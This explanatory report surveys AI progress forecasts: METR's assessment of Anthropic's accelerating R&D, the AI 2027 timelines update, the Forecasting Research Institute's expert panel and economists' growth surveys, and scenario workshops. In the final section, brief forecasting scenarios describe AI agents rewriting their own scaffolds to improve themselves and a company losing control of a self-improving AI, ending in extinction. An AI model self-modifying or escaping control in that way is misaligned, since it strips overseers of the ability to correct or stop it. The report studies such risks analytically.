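The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. He also reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

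METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck holding progress back. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. So far the speed-up comes from people working with AI, while the later steps in *AI 2027* require AI that works without people.

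The estimate implies that researchers now get far more done. Cotra puts the increase at about tenfold today, starting from a calculation that doubling the overall pace initially takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had earlier calculated a smaller increase from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the code is as good as before, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. By the formulas above, that would speed up overall progress by only about a third. The two calculations don't contradict each other, because Kwa counted only the effect of coding agents, and for an earlier period. Together they suggest either that AI now helps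 with much more than coding, or that a good part of the doubling has other causes.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this situation. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automated AI research is a plausible cause. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that models from as early as mid-July may have crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic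 risk from them was low.

The *AI 2027* forecast changed within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reason in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that level five months later. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A five-month lead on this one measure, at one company, is compatible with the 70% to 90% they calculated across many measures in August.

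Others revised their forecasts in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics. Most of these revisions respond to the same heavily redacted assessment, so they are not independent evidence.

### Can every step be plausible and the whole story unlikely?

A detailed story feels more convincing than a vague one, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. This objection applies to any narrated scenario, including Plateau, which requires a shortage of data, the failure of synthetic data, verifiers that agents can fool, and a loss of investment.

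Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps as if they were independent makes the scenario look too unlikely when each step makes the next more likely. A company with a superhuman coder is much more likely than one without to get a superhuman researcher soon. Many details are also unnecessary to the outcome. China did not merge its AI companies in mid-2026, which makes the full story of *AI 2027* false, but coding automation went ahead anyway. Rapid growth by 2030 could also come about in other ways, so it is more likely than this particular route to it.

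The objection is stronger against the few steps the take-off requires. AI must become able to do all the coding, and then all the research. The later milestones must be as close together as the authors guessed, and neither experiments nor training time can slow the loop much. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the take-off would have a 24% chance. Evidence from 2026 has made the early steps considerably more likely, but it does not bear directly on the multipliers of 250 or 2,000 that produce the last and fastest part of the story.

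## The expert panel that forecasts slow, moderate and rapid progress

The narrated scenarios come from small groups, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to hundreds of people on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it roughly every month for at least three years. Most of the questions are about measurable outcomes, such as an AI system's score on a test. The broadest is which of three descriptions will best fit AI at the end of 2030. The institute later corrected how it first reported the answers to that question.

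### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, industry staff through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers through the staff pages of think tanks. It also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

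Only 280 of the about 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, or 7%, completed a survey. In industry the share was 3.5%. The panel's other 59 experts came by other routes, such as recommendations. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do most good, compared with 14% of invitees. The institute counts anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties. Only 8% of participants worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. To correct for such differences, the institute gives some people's answers more weight than others', and it counts each of the four professions equally. The weighting hardly changed the results, but it cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how excited people are about AI.

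The panel also includes 60 superforecasters. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest by doing very well on a public forecasting site. Both mainly covered geopolitics, so the title is evidence of general forecasting skill but not of special knowledge of AI. About 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most had joined the institute's earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

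According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, which drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

### How the institute combines and scores the answers

For many numerical questions, each panelist gives three figures: those they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The institute usually reports the median of the panelists' middle figures. When the answers must add up to 100%, as with the three scenarios, it reports averages, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

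Experts get about $167 per survey, and panelists can also win prizes for accuracy. The scoring rules reward people for saying what they really think. For a yes-or-no event, the institute uses the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports p can expect a score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². This is lowest when p is 0.3, so reporting a higher or lower probability worsens their expected score. A similar rule applies to forecasts that give three figures. For the lowest figure, a guess that is too high carries three times the penalty of one that is too low by the same amount.

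The institute settles most questions with published data. If none exist, it can appoint outside experts or ask the panel for its best estimate at the time. No dataset can show which scenario came true, so in December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches what happened.

### The three descriptions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how much people use it. A capability counts if an AI system is about as reliable as people who did the work professionally in 2025 and the computing it uses costs no more than such a person would earn in the same time.

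| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews and data analysis, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated labs, helped by people, quickly improve existing technology | Years of research take days to months and yield major inventions |
| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
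| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Assistance and management | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Operational projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing house or film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
| Cars | Cannot yet drive everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
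| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world, fix the plumbing, and outdo most people |

Each scenario covers many abilities, which may not advance together. If programming in 2030 matches the rapid scenario and robotics matches the slow one, panelists will have to decide which matters more. The institute told them that such a mixture was possible and asked them which scenario would match best overall.

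### The first answers, and the reasons for them

In the first survey, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for moderate. The middle half of experts put the chance of rapid progress between 10% and 30%. The average member of the public gave it 26%, although the public expected less progress than the experts on most other questions.

Panelists gave only one figure per scenario, so their answers show how much they disagreed but not how unsure each person was. Other questions show both. On the share of sales of newly approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, a quarter of experts gave a central estimate of 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more. Individuals were almost as unsure: the median expert's own low and high figures were 10% and 43%. Murphy and colleagues separate the two sources of spread with a standard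 identity:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average expectations

Disagreement among the experts accounts for 52% of the variance on the drug question, so nearly half would remain even if they all agreed.

The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared the professions in pairs on each question about progress, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Economists were therefore not clearly more sceptical than people in the AI industry, though the groups were small enough that moderate differences could have gone undetected. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress.

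In their written explanations, experts who thought rapid progress likely pointed to the steady gains from larger models and more data. Some extrapolated METR's time horizons to tasks of weeks or months by the late 2020s, and many expected AI to speed up its own improvement. Those who expected slow progress cited a lack of good training data, the cost of compute and, above all, energy. They also often argued that even the moderate scenario would need a fundamentally new kind of AI, which they thought unlikely to arrive in time.

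Some of these disagreements about causes can be tested, but experts also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought recent progress had been immense and expected highly autonomous systems. A third called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

Most of the panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Several experts cited executives' past predictions, such as Elon Musk's on self-driving cars. Others argued that speeding up one part of the economy makes the remaining bottlenecks more costly. That is a good reason to expect slow economic change but a weaker reason to doubt the rapid scenario, which only requires the capability to exist.

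### A share of the vote is not a probability

The institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Its report, published on 10 November 2025, nevertheless presented the answers as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

A post on the EA Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), uses an election to explain the problem. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could easily be 80% or 90%, rather than 55%.

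The same thing can happen with the scenarios. For example, an expert might think rapid progress has a 10% chance but also expect panelists to disagree about what they have seen.

| If 2030 is really closest to | Expert's probability | Share of panel expected to choose "rapid" | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 10% | 70% | 7 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| Slow | 40% | 5% | 2 points |

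The best answer to the institute's question is 19%, the sum of the last column. This is almost twice the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. The two figures would be equal if the expert expected everyone to judge the outcome correctly, because the shares would then be 100%, 0% and 0%.

Panelists with very different beliefs can also give the same answer. A panelist should answer 20% if they see a 20% chance of a take-off so obvious that everyone would vote for "rapid", and no chance that anyone would vote for it otherwise. A panelist who rules out rapid progress should also answer 20% if they assume that a fifth of the panel will call whatever happens "rapid".

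Commenting in a personal capacity, one of the report's authors defended the design on the grounds that the institute can check a predicted vote against the real one and reward accuracy, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. The author also argued that a large group's judgement is a reasonable stand-in for the truth, and at first agreed only to add that the figures referred to the "best matching" scenario. After further criticism, including from titotal, who had also criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the institute changed its wording in early December 2025. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute made the same change in its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

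The correction makes the description accurate, but the panelists' probabilities are still unknown. If every panelist had expected a tenth of the panel to misjudge the outcome, whichever way it went, an answer of 23% would correspond to a probability of about 16%. But some panelists probably gave their own probability instead of the expected vote, since the question came with several pages of scenarios and even the institute confused the two in its report. The figure is only a rough guide to how likely experts thought rapid progress was. Asking for both the probability and the expected vote would have avoided this problem, and the forecasts could still have been scored.

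### How slow is the slow scenario?

The same post also objects that the slow scenario is very ambitious and that panelists had no slower option. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to pick a world with dishwasher-loading robots, which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect until 2032. Calling that world "slow" could also lead people to treat it as the minimum and so raise their other estimates.

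The report's author replied that "best matching" covers any world with less progress than the slow scenario. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful, and other LEAP questions cover a wider range. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, which shows how much people disagreed about AI's abilities in 2025 but doesn't remove the concern about the label.

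The wording of a question can change the answers. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. The report attributes this to a special difficulty with very small probabilities, which is plausible and may not apply to answers around 25%. Measuring how much the labels affected the answers would require a second version of the scenario question.

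The slow scenario has AI agents completing eight-hour programming jobs about half the time, well beyond GPT-5's 50% horizon of about three and a half hours in 2025. The 28% is therefore not the chance of a plateau, although the first version of the report described it that way.

### The survey on automated AI research

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey on AI's role in AI research. Many of the questions concerned indirect signs that AI was speeding up progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a very hard programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

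The test is small, so this looks more dramatic than it is. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Still, the institute had found the same bias in an earlier tournament, where both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three other benchmarks.

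The experts' other answers suggest that they did not expect automated research to transform AI companies by 2030. The median expert thought the leading companies' value per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million, about 7% a year. It would probably rise much faster if AI were replacing most researchers, unless investors had already priced this in. The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, which is within the range projected by the International Energy Agency.

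### What had changed by mid-2026

On 2 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published its next broad look at AI progress, based on a survey it had opened in April. The survey repeated a question from the first one about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. The top four levels of the answer scale are level 7, a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8, a "technology of the century", such as electricity; level 9, a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture; and level 10, the rise of humans.

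Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The higher averages could mean that people expect AI to arrive sooner, to matter more once it arrives, or both.

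The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

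The 2050 date assumes this happens before 2100, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people, but they cast further doubt on the 23% for rapid progress. AI in the rapid scenario is about as capable as this definition requires, and the scenario also includes excellent robots. It would be strange for experts to think that scenario about as likely by 2030 as general intelligence alone by 2039. They probably meant only that many panelists would find "rapid" the closest of three labels.

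The time horizon forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5, implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert did not expect 80% success on eight-hour software tasks until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the 2030 forecast implies a doubling time of about three years. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

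| Group | 80% horizon expected by the end of 2026 | Median date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply that the trend would continue for eight months and then almost stop. Some experts may have had a reason to expect this, such as a shortage of compute. It seems more likely that many people follow recent data when asked about the next few months and default to general caution when asked for a date years away. Most of the experts probably also answered before METR published its result for the Mythos preview.

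The institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, too, but its June summary gives no date.

### Later surveys, and whom to believe

Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute ask about the consequences of AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy. The next survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers the benefits. The panel's forecasts include a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid, but its original question did not establish how likely rapid progress is.

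The institute hopes to learn eventually from the panel's record whose long-range forecasts deserve the most trust. Its earlier tournament gave little support for this hope, because the people who forecast well over the short term did not share any particular view of the long term. Murphy and colleagues expect to test more precisely for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term views as LEAP's questions come due in 2027 and 2030.

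In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reports that several AI systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters on its test of forecasting skill. Early in 2026, before this finding, it reported when panelists thought AI would overtake superforecasters on the test. Good Judgment, which supplies the panel's superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the summary left out nuances in the full report.

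## Economists' forecasts if progress is rapid

The panel's scenarios do not specify how fast the economy would grow or how many people would still work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both in a separate survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) each published the results as a working paper.

### Who answered, and what they forecast

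The institute invited 4,866 experts and kept 121 in its final sample. These were 69 economists and 52 people it calls "AI experts", of whom 27 came from AI companies and 25 were AI policy researchers. It also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. To compensate, the institute gives more weight to experienced and North American economists. The survey took eight hours on average, so respondents gave their answers more thought than is usual, but they were a small and self-selected group.

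Respondents first forecast each quantity without assuming a particular pace of AI progress. They then forecast the same quantities assuming that progress by the end of 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid, and gave each scenario a probability. The scenarios are almost the same as the panel's, but the probability question is better. It asks how likely each scenario is to be experts' most common choice in 2030, so the answers are probabilities rather than expected shares of a vote.

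| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These figures are averages; the middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%, and the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%.

An outright forecast should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. For annual US growth from 2025 to 2029, the median economist expected 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid:

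0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The median unconditional forecast was also 2.5%, although a weighted average of conditional medians doesn't have to match the unconditional median. If rapid progress had a 50% chance and the probabilities of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the weighted average would be 2.8%. Most of the evidence for faster progress came out after the survey closed, but the economists' conditional forecasts imply that it would barely change their outlook for growth in this decade.

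### Growth of 3.5% or 4%?

The table gives economists' median forecasts. The brackets show the medians of their low and high estimates. Each economist thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below their low estimate and a 90% chance of falling below their high estimate. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Outright | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
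|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% (57.3 to 65.0) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7 to 62.3) |
| Participation, start of 2050 | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) |

The study's abstract gives growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario, while most summaries give 3.5%. Both figures are for 2045 to 2049, but they come from different groups. The 3.5% is the median forecast of economists alone. The abstract's figure is the median for "experts", meaning economists and AI experts together, which was 4.0%. AI experts alone expected 5.3%, with a range of 2.3% to 9.3%. The combined experts' median for 2025 to 2029 is also 3.5%.

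The economists' figure also depends on the weighting. Without it, their median for 2045 to 2049 would also be 4.0%, and participation in 2050 would be 58% instead of 55%. The institute points out that these changes are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. But they are large compared with the differences between scenarios, so the medians are less precise than the decimal point suggests.

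Even 4% growth would have a precedent, because the US economy grew at about that rate from 1951 to 1973, when its population was growing faster. Every group's median was far below the 30% a year that some researchers consider possible with advanced AI.

The forecast for jobs is further from recent experience. Labor force participation was 62.6% in January 2025 and last had an annual average below 60% in the 1960s. The institute attributes about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 if progress is rapid. It multiplies the 4.2-point difference between the slow and rapid scenarios by today's population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, which gives 11 million, then rounds down. This figure compares two hypothetical scenarios, which may differ in more than their AI. Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so most of the people who lost jobs would have stopped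 looking for work.

The dates limit what the growth forecasts can show. The first growth period ends at the beginning of 2030, about a year before the date the scenarios describe, so the rapid scenario's most capable systems might not exist until after the period the 3.3% forecast covers. The second period starts in 2045, and the survey did not cover the years between.

### Two ways to disagree about growth

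Two people can disagree about future economic growth because they expect AI to progress differently or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. The institute set out to test Cunningham's 2025 analysis, which had concluded that the disagreement was mainly about AI progress. The study's appendix illustrates the institute's method with two invented forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall expectation |
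|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A and B differ mostly in how likely they think rapid AI progress is. If B adopted A's probability and changed nothing else, B's overall expectation would rise to 3.8%, closing most of the gap with A's. Each is also unsure how the economy would do in either case, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise.

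The institute pools everyone's forecasts and divides the total variance into four parts.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy, given the AI | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the AI | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the AI | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
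| Disagreement about the AI | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For A and B, disagreement about AI matters more than three times as much as disagreement about its effects. Among the real economists, disagreement about AI accounts for only about 2% of their disagreement over growth to 2030, and even less of their disagreement over participation in 2050.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is the sum of the last two rows of the growth column. Nearly all of it comes from individual economists' uncertainty about how fast AI will progress, and only 0.3% comes from disagreement among them.

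The result partly follows from how modest the conditional forecasts are. The contribution of disagreement about AI is

D² × Var(p)

where D is the difference in average growth between rapid progress and the alternative, and Var(p) is the variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress. For A and B, D is 5.4 points. The economists' published results imply a D of only about one point, so even large differences in p hardly affect their growth forecasts. If D were 5.4 for them as well and nothing else changed, disagreement about AI would make up roughly a third of all their disagreement. So the finding does not show that the pace of AI is unimportant, only that it matters little to people who expect even rapid progress to add about a point to growth.

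The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave low and high figures only for their outright and rapid forecasts. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about the economy. Economists disagreed widely on that question, but their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that merging them misattributes at most about two of the 16 percentage points.

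A second sample supports the result. In February 2026 the institute gave its expert panel a shorter version of the survey. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but had the same unconditional growth forecast of 2.5% to 2030.

Another survey on the pace of AI would therefore improve growth forecasts less than evidence on what firms do with capable systems, how quickly displaced workers find other jobs, and which shortages limit production. Much of the uncertainty would remain even with that evidence, because recessions, wars and immigration policy also affect growth. Learning that the rapid scenario had come true could even make forecasters less sure. The standard deviation of economists' pooled forecasts for growth to 2030 is 1.5 points overall, 1.4 if progress is not rapid, and 2.0 if it is.

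### Did respondents take the rapid scenario at face value?

Growth of 3.5% seems low for a world in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. One explanation is that respondents pictured weaker AI than the scenario described. If so, their forecasts provide little evidence about what the described AI would do.

Their written reasons give this objection some support. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who departed from the scenario's wording usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. It considers this reassuring because people who make the same changes are still forecasting for roughly the same world. But a shared change can still bias the median. AI cannot take over most physical work without excellent robots, so assuming slower progress in robotics probably lowers the growth forecasts.

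Individual economists interpreted the scenario very differently. One thought rapid progress would bring "incremental improvements" and based this mainly on AI companies' sales, which is hard to reconcile with AI that outperforms most workers. Another, whose median for 2045 to 2049 was 3.5%, acknowledged that AI in the scenario could do everything described, but their explanation mentioned only robots good enough for advanced manufacturing and for filling labour shortages. Others took the description literally. One expected unprecedented productivity and thought sustainable growth could not exceed around 20% a year. Another thought there was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

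The study's appendix reproduces only a few dozen reasons, which a language model helped select for quality, so they can't show how common each reading was. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 if progress is rapid. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 46.6%, against 58% for the rest. A substantial minority therefore forecast a transformed economy, though the overall median doesn't reflect this.

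The questions about occupations are harder to interpret. Respondents ranked groups of jobs by how much employment would grow by 2030. Economists' rankings hardly changed when they assumed rapid progress, and the changes were unrelated to how exposed each occupation is to language models. That is odd if they were picturing AI that performs at least as well as any paralegal or customer service worker. But each person ranked only ten of the 43 groups, and employers might not have reacted to such AI by the start of 2030.

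The institute acknowledges that respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the survey charted prominently beside each question. A version of the survey without the charts would show how much they affected the forecasts.

### Can bottlenecks and slow adoption justify the numbers?

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity did in factories. Companies have to reorganise before they benefit, and power stations, chips and robots take time to build. Some gains never appear in official growth figures, such as those from free chatbots or from AI making medical diagnoses cheaper.

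This argument is a convincing defence of the forecast for 2025 to 2029, especially since that period ends before the scenario's date. It is weaker for the late 2040s, when companies would have had at least 14 years to adopt the technology. A few economists gave a better argument for that period: the boom might already be over. One expected AI to spread faster than electricity because companies can rent it through the cloud, and expected most of its effect on output to be complete by 2050. On this view, growth might be very fast in the 2030s and ordinary again by 2045. The survey cannot distinguish this path from one with no boom. When the institute projects the size of the economy in 2050, it assumes that growth changes smoothly between the two periods.

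Under that assumption, the economy of 2050 would be about 40% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. A simple model shows how severe the bottlenecks would have to be. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions, AI takes over a share s of the work at no cost, and the workers it frees all move to the remaining tasks. Output then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Even in a model where every task is a potential bottleneck, a 40% rise in output implies that AI does only about 29% of the work (s) two decades after becoming able to do most of it. The true share could be higher, because machines cost money and some freed workers would leave the labour force. Economists also often mentioned an ageing population and trade wars, but these would slow growth in both scenarios, so they don't explain why the forecasts differ so little. Political upheaval caused by AI, which several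 respondents feared, could explain it.

Regulation, a shortage of robots or a preference for human service could keep the share that low. The modest forecast for the 2040s therefore depends on adoption staying slow long after the technology works, or on a boom that begins and ends in the years the survey did not cover.

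## Workshops: what small groups produce and how far to trust it

The economists answered their survey separately. In a workshop, people hear each other's reasons and can change their minds, so they can work through questions too complicated for a survey. But a persuasive speaker can sway the rest. The workshops described here had between 11 and about 30 participants.

### Dramatic stories and cautious numbers

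Threshold 2030 brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston for two days in October 2024. Metaculus and the research group Convergence Analysis hosted it, with money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Conference Report*, describe the three versions of AI in 2030 that participants worked with:

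- Scenario 1: more powerful versions of the language models of 2024, which still wait for instructions and don't act independently
- Scenario 2: systems that outperform people at 95% of well-defined tasks, but need oversight and are worse at combining tasks and communicating with people
- Scenario 3: systems that outperform people at all cognitive work and could replace almost any worker

Today's agents have already passed Scenario 1.

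On the first day, participants separately wrote more than 100 pages about how each scenario would affect jobs, prices, politics and the law. Their accounts of Scenario 3 included 40% unemployment, a universal basic income, and AI systems that draft most political agendas. On the second day, five groups drew cause-and-effect diagrams. In one group's diagram, the speed of AI adoption depended on regulation, cost, access to good models, and practical matters such as whether workers trust it. Another group expected developing countries to supply the AI industry with energy and raw materials but lose some of the work that rich countries outsource to them.

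The main debate was about labour's share of global income in 2030. One side expected it to fall because AI was starting to replace workers, for example in call centres, instead of helping them. The other side argued that AI would spread too slowly to have much effect by 2030 and might make workers more productive. Opinion converged on a roughly stable share, partly because earlier technologies such as the internet had barely changed it.

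The participants' forecasts for 2030 were similarly cautious. They expected 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers and a 2% rise in global unemployment. The stories of 40% unemployment assumed Scenario 3, while the forecasts reflected what participants expected to happen. Someone who sees a 20% chance of 40% unemployment and otherwise expects 5% would have a median forecast of 5%, but an average expectation of 12%.

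Cheng and colleagues conclude that practical obstacles will limit AI's spread through 2030 even if capabilities advance rapidly. The forecasts alone don't support this conclusion, because participants may have thought rapid advances unlikely. The arguments in the debate are better evidence for it. The later survey of economists avoided this ambiguity by separately asking for outright and conditional forecasts.

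### Forecasting what a policy would change

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran AI Pathways, a two-day workshop that used scenarios to generate forecasting questions. The organisers wrote four stories set in 2030 that differ in how fast AI takes off, how many developers lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate.

In "The Pause Perdures", society deliberately keeps AI at about GPT-4's level or slightly above. In "Gatekeeper", an international non-profit organisation runs the only superintelligent system and helps prevent rivals. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build general AI, people hand over more and more decisions, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, loses control, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

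About 20 forecasters and subject experts identified developments that would push the world towards each story, then forecast related policies and their effects. Metaculus reports the median answer to each question, with five or six people answering on average. Participants saw a 7% chance that by 2027 AI agents would be banned from calling the language models that run them. They put the chance that agents would improve themselves by rewriting their own scaffolds at 90% without the ban and 67% with it.

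These figures imply an overall chance of 0.07 × 67 + 0.93 × 90, or about 88%. Making the ban ten percentage points more likely would lower that by only 2.3 points, even if the ban caused the whole difference between 67% and 90%. The ban might not cause all of it, because a government willing to impose the ban would probably take other precautions too.

Some of the forecasts sound more alarming than they are. Participants saw an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030, but a disaster counted if it led a senior official of any permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. They put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then at 2%, although one of the four stories ends in extinction.

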